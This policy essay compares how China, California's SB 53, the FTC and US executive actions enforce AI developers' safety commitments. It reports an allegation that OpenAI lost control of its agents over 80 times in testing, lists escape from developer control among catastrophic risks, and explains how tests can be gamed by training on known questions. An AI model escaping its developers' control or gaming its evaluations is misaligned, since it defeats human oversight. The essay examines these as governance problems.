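California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

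The accusations are nevertheless close to what SB 53 was meant to address. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept running tests despite evidence that it couldn't contain its models. The older laws may suit the case better because he wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

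The suit has also given outsiders new information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A court hasn't ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

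### The federal deception investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry, so it doesn't need a special AI law to investigate a broken promise. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

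This investigation could cover promises that state law doesn't, such as those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary policies, although a subpoena isn't an accusation. If a company advertises a safeguard it doesn't have, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive, even if the safeguard was promised only in a voluntary policy.

The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. That may be hard to show for a technical policy that few customers have read. A company that openly weakens its policy isn't deceiving anyone about the new version. For a first deception, the FTC usually gets an order to change the practice, with fines only if the company later breaks it.

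### The White House accord

President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, like the ones AI companies made to the White House in 2023, but it now has some deadlines. On 3 December the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

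The companies are therefore supposed to hire their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. This needn't be a problem if the auditors spend January preparing. But a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an accounting firm, and outsiders would learn little from that.

### Licensing by another name

The federal government has used its strongest powers without accusing a company of breaking its own policy. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. The legal journal Just Security argues that it couldn't lawfully have created one unless an existing or new law authorized it.

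On 12 June the Commerce Department used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the restriction on Fable 5 as a ban on its use by foreigners. A company that can't reliably tell which of its users are foreign may have to withdraw a model from everyone to obey such a ban. Anthropic was able to restore both models on 1 July.

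The administration then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of administration-approved partners, according to PYMNTS. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "de facto" licensing system in the title of an October analysis. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion and describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

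The framework is secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August without publishing it, and was still refusing to release information about it in early November, The Information reported. Outsiders therefore can't tell which results would make the government object to a release, or how a developer could challenge its decision. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" to Politico.

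The American government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, as the CAC does. But it could publish the criteria for choosing models, the deadlines and the name of the deciding agency without revealing any test. China publishes its filing rules and pass marks, so the American procedure is harder to check in this respect.

### How close this comes to state enforcement

Under SB 53, California can now punish a developer for breaking its own safety policy, which no authority could clearly do in 2024. But the state can do so only after a violation, and it has apparently not yet announced a fine under the law. The attorney general doesn't test or approve models before launch. A company that expects to break its framework can also change it first, whereas a Chinese company can't rewrite the CAC's rules.

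The EU goes further because the Commission can demand documents, test a model and have it withdrawn, but the EU doesn't require a permit before launch. The Commission has had the power to fine AI model providers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will use that power.

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic is closest to what the CAC can do, since it kept finished models off the market against their developer's will. But the CAC has a regular procedure for more than a thousand services, while the US government has intervened case by case and without clear rules, which Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy". Developers can't prepare for such decisions as they would for a known test, and outsiders can't infer from a decision to allow one model how safe the next one is.

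### Does the law reward vague promises?

If breaking a promise is illegal, a company's lawyers have a good reason to remove promises the company might break. They would probably cut promises like xAI's numerical limit on dishonest answers and OpenAI's risk tiers. OpenAI wouldn't have faced the September complaint if it had promised only to "consider" the four risks.

SB 53 does little to prevent this. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A framework has to cover ten topics, but a company can describe its approach to each without committing to a number. Outsiders would then be promised less and would find it harder to check what remained.

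Supporters of these laws can reply that the fines are too small to have much influence on how a company writes its policy. Suppose a precise promise has a 10 percent chance of being broken, and the state would then have a 50 percent chance of winning a $1 million fine. The expected cost is

0.10 × 0.50 × $1,000,000 = $50,000.

A large developer might easily accept that cost to reassure customers, staff and regulators. Vague frameworks also have drawbacks. An auditor in Illinois may have to report that a promise was too unclear to check, and a company that wants to satisfy the EU has to explain how it assesses and reduces each risk.

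The evidence from the companies' behaviour since January 2026 is mixed. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it had other reasons, mainly its competitors. OpenAI published its risk tiers in May, knowing that California could hold it to them.

The reply works only while fines stay small. With a $900 million fine, the expected cost in the example would be $45 million, and a cautious lawyer would probably delete the number. Raising California's maximum fine could therefore lead companies to keep their promises more carefully but also to promise less. The EU partly avoids this problem because a company must still reduce systemic risks even if its framework is vague. An American state could similarly require a measurable limit for each major risk. New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to try this first, if its rulemaking power proves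 broad enough.

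## The same four failures under each system

The differences between the systems are easiest to see when the same thing goes wrong in each. Each of the four hypothetical failures below happens to a company with a public chatbot in China, to a Western developer with a purely voluntary safety framework, and to a large Western developer that California's SB 53 requires to follow its own framework.

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, and its strictest duties also depend on revenue. Smaller developers' safety policies are therefore still voluntary, as are promises that a large developer makes outside its legal framework.

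### A failed test a week before launch

A Chinese model fails if its qualified rate is too low. Western tests often have no such pass mark, so the closest equivalent to failing is when testers break through the safeguards the model needs.

Suppose the Chinese company measures a qualified rate of 86 percent in its own test. Nobody else knows, and it can retrain the model and try again. If officials get the same result, the provincial office returns the application and the company misses its launch date. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, cites Chinese lawyers who said the CAC had outsourced such tests to outside agencies, so an agency's staff may know too. Some applicants may go through repeated fixes and tests for a long time without the public seeing any of it.

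The Chinese check is weaker when a company only replaces the model in a service that already has a filing, because the company then reassesses the new model itself. In the appendix to the national standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the check on updates covers only whether a record of each reassessment exists. The 90 percent minimum still applies, but officials would have to read the record or test the new model to discover that the model had failed.

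At a Western developer with a voluntary policy, testers report the failure to executives, who can delay the launch, improve the safeguards, limit access to trusted customers or accept the risk. If the model launches, the public learns what the company puts in the system card, which may cover only the final, successful test. If the company cancels the model, the public may never hear of it.

Under SB 53, the same executives make the same decision, and no official has to approve it. But the company breaks the law if it launches in violation of its framework or makes a false statement about the result. The attorney general would probably need a tip from an employee to find out, and could act only after the launch.

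### A launch without the assessment or report

An app store might stop the Chinese service before anyone can download it. Pi and colleagues report that some stores require an algorithm filing number for new listings, though a website can avoid this check. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down unfiled services in enforcement sweeps, particularly those with many users or illegal content. A chatbot with few users and no illegal content could therefore run for months.

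Users can notice the missing filing number, but the CAC or its local office decides what to do. It would probably have the service removed or order the company to complete the filing. The public might later read about the case without learning the company's name.

Anyone can see on launch day that a Western developer has released a model without a system card. Under a voluntary framework, the company can publish the card late or argue that the model didn't need one, and the model stays available either way.

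SB 53 makes the missing report a violation in itself. A campaign group can show that the report is missing by pointing to the company's website, so it doesn't need a leak. The attorney general then decides whether to seek a fine, but the law's penalty section includes no power to take the model offline.

### Loosening the rule for a finished model

A Western developer whose model can't meet a rule can rewrite the rule without outside permission, even under SB 53. Outsiders usually learn of the change only when it takes effect.

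A Chinese company would have to persuade the authorities to revise the national standard. SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022), a translation by a European standards project in China, sets out the procedure for a recommended standard:

1. Anyone, including a company, can propose a project. The national standards agency normally takes public comments for at least 30 days before it approves one.
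2. A working group writes a draft and an explanation. If the project revises an existing national standard, the explanation must compare the old and new technical content.
3. The public normally gets at least 60 days to comment on both documents.
4. A technical committee reviews the draft. If its members vote, at least three quarters must approve, and the drafters can't take part in the review.
5. The agency publishes the new standard and allows a transition period, during which companies may follow either version.

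The two comment periods alone take three months, and the committee can have 18 months to prepare the text for approval. A company with a finished model would rarely want to wait that long. But if a looser standard is already in progress, the company can use it as soon as the agency issues it, even before it takes effect.

The agency can also act more quickly by changing individual requirements with an amendment sheet or by issuing an interpretation that has the same force as the standard. It must publish an interpretation within 20 days.

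The AI safety standard went through most of this in public. Comments were open from 23 May to 22 July 2024, exactly 60 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted standard basic requirements for security of generative artificial intelligence services*. The final text went online on 30 June 2025, four months before it took effect. With the draft, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), outsiders can trace when each change happened:

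| Provision | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft | Final standard, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make weapons | Included | Removed | Removed |
| Check on the supply chain for chips and software | Required | Required | Removed |
| 90 percent qualified rate | In the main text | Only in a reference appendix | In the main text |
| Suspending users who enter illegal content | After three times in a row or five in a day | After a number of times the company chooses | After a number of times the company chooses |

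The warning about deception and weapons was already missing from the draft, so the public could object to its removal. The supply-chain check disappeared only after the comment period, so outsiders could not comment on its removal. The 90 percent minimum also returned to the main text at that late stage, which made the standard firmer.

Readers had to find the deletions themselves. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* points out that the February 2024 document wasn't a national standard, so the duty to compare old and new content probably didn't apply.

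Less formal documents can move faster. Drafts of seven national standards released on 26 August 2026 were open for comment for the usual 60 days, according to USITO (2026), a trade group for American technology companies, but a 17 April notice in LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) gave readers nine days to comment on the guidelines. Final texts can also be hard to find. China finalised a companion standard on data labelling in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the final version when it published *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of the draft.

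Changes in what officials ask for in practice are the hardest to detect. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, cites advice from NetEase, which sells compliance services, that provincial offices often demand more than the published minimum. NetEase recommended at least 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of 97 percent instead of 95. An office that informally asks for 97 percent can return to 95, or accept 93 from a company it wants to help, without changing any document.

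Western developers can also loosen their policies informally, because they interpret the policies themselves and can read them more leniently without changing the text. In both systems, comparing published texts therefore catches only some of the loosening. China's formal procedure does let outsiders object before a new rule applies, which a voluntary framework usually doesn't.

### A danger the test doesn't cover

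The Chinese model could pass the official assessment even if it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, because the national standard has no test for help with weapons.

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from September 2025, warns that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It proposes, among other countermeasures, keeping sensitive data from these fields out of training. A later draft standard on classifying AI applications has similarly broad risk categories, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*.

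These documents haven't closed the gap in the filing test. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks. It also reports that a government-affiliated institute examined 15 Chinese code-writing models in 2025 and rated two as high risk. So a state body can find a dangerous ability outside the filing procedure, perhaps long after launch. The CAC could then intervene, for example on national security grounds, but nothing guarantees that the public would hear why.

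A Western framework is more likely to cover the pathogen, but it also has gaps. If the voluntary developer has no threshold for hacking and its testers notice that a new model is very good at it, no safeguard becomes mandatory. The executives decide whether to write a new rule, and the public depends on them or an outside tester to report the problem.

SB 53 narrows that gap because it defines the risks a framework must address. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to very large financial damage. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dangers the law names include help with weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. A company that ignored hacking would therefore risk a lawsuit, but the law might not cover a model that was exceptionally good at manipulating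 voters.

The EU's code covers harmful manipulation. It also asks companies to define at least one risk level that no current model has reached. This is meant to make them plan for abilities before models have them, but it helps only if they guess the right kind of ability.

### The results side by side

| Failure | Question | Public service in China | Voluntary Western framework | Western framework under SB 53 |
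|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test | Who finds out, and when? | The company or officials, before launch | The company, before launch | The company, before launch |
| | Who decides, and what follows? | Officials block a new service; the company may decide alone on an update | Executives fix, delay or launch | Executives decide, but may face a fine after launch |
| | What does the public learn? | Nothing | What the system card reports, if the model launches | A summary of the results, if the model launches |
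| Missing assessment or report | Who finds out, and when? | App stores, officials or users, sometimes after months | Anyone, on launch day | Anyone, on launch day |
| | Who decides, and what follows? | The CAC or a local office orders removal or correction | The company publishes late or not at all | The attorney general can seek a fine |
| | What does the public learn? | That the number is missing, and perhaps an anonymous case | That the report is missing | That the report is missing, and perhaps a lawsuit |
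| Loosened rule | Who finds out, and when? | Anyone, usually months ahead, unless the change is informal | Anyone who compares versions, usually once the rule applies | Anyone who compares versions, within 30 days |
| | Who decides, and what follows? | Standards officials, or a local office informally; the model may pass | The company; the model may launch | The company; the model may launch |
| | What does the public learn? | The drafts and final text, but not informal demands | The new text, if the company publishes it | The new text and a justification |
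| Danger outside the test | Who finds out, and when? | The company, a state institute or users, perhaps after launch | The company, outside testers or users, perhaps after launch | The company, outside testers or users, perhaps after launch |
| | Who decides, and what follows? | The company, until the CAC learns of it and intervenes | The company may add a rule | The company, or the attorney general if the law covers the risk |
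| | What does the public learn? | Whatever officials or researchers announce | Whatever the company or testers publish | The same, plus any findings the law requires in its reports |

The law matters most when a report is missing, because the violation is public and someone can punish it. It matters much less when a company loosens its own rule.

### The case for keeping results confidential

A published test is easy to game. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 80 percent of new questions, and its developer has trained it to answer every question it has seen before. If s is the share of test questions the developer has seen, the measured rate is

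s + (1 − s) × 0.80.

When s is one half, the result is 0.90, so the developer could reach the Chinese minimum by learning half the questions without making the model better at anything else.

Publication can also create a hazard. A transcript in which a tester gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen shows other people how to do it. Attackers could even use a table of scores to choose which model to try first. Companies may also tell an inspector more if their competitors won't read what they disclose.

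These are good reasons to protect the questions and the successful attacks, but weaker reasons to hide the model version, the test date and whether the model passed. The developer is the one who can train the model to the test, and it learns something from every failed attempt whether or not the public sees the result. If publishing the result would point attackers to an unfixed weakness, officials could wait until the company has fixed it.

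For a model with open weights, a fix may never reach every copy, so delaying disclosure is less useful. Users who run the model also have a reason to know about the weakness. Officials would have to weigh the benefit of warning users against the risk of helping attackers, and a general rule of secrecy commits them in advance to withholding the warning.

### The case against sanctions nobody can inspect

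An official who can block a product without giving a public reason can do so to help a local competitor, punish a company for political disloyalty or put pressure on a foreign government. The official can just as easily be lenient in secret. This worry applies to the secret American testing framework as well as to the CAC.

The problem can arise without corruption. Suppose two companies apply with similar chatbots, and one waits two months while the other waits eight. The slower company's model may have failed on something important, or its reviewer may have been stricter. Without the results, outsiders can't tell which, and the company may not know either. If it doesn't, it has more reason to study what officials like than to make its model safer.

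A defender of confidentiality can answer that secrecy isn't evidence of abuse. Publishing a reason doesn't prevent abuse, since an official can give a safety reason for a political decision. Early publication could also ruin a company over a test result that turns out to be wrong. The most important safeguard is that an independent body, such as a court or a parliamentary committee meeting in private, can examine the evidence.

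That answer is persuasive where such a body exists and companies dare to use it, but less so for a Chinese applicant that would have to challenge the regulator whose approval it needs. Publishing the outcome, the date and the rule involved would at least let outsiders look for patterns in who gets delayed, though it wouldn't prove that a decision was fair.

### How bank supervision combines the two

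American bank supervisors have long combined confidential inspections with public outcomes. Examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5, and the bank may not publish its rating. Supervisors keep ratings secret because news of a bad one could make depositors withdraw their money and cause the failure supervisors want to prevent.

But supervisors generally have to publish final formal orders, though they can delay publication if it would seriously threaten the bank's safety. A bank can contest such an order before a judge. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) publishes the number of problem banks every quarter without naming them. When a failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general reviews what went wrong, including the supervisors' work.

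The Federal Reserve's stress tests are a closer match for the worry about gaming. The Fed calculates how large banks would cope with a severe recession and publishes each bank's results, but for years it kept the full details of its models secret, partly so that banks couldn't adjust their business to the test without reducing their risk. Banking groups sued over this secrecy in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models for comment.

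Bank supervision also supports the worry about hidden sanctions. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent banks confidential letters asking them to pause activities involving cryptocurrency. The rule on publishing formal orders didn't cover these letters, so outsiders couldn't read and judge them until they became public after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Critics saw an attempt to cut off a legal industry, while defenders pointed to the risks for banks.

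A Chinese regulator that copied only that rule would leave the same gap, because a returned application isn't a formal order either.
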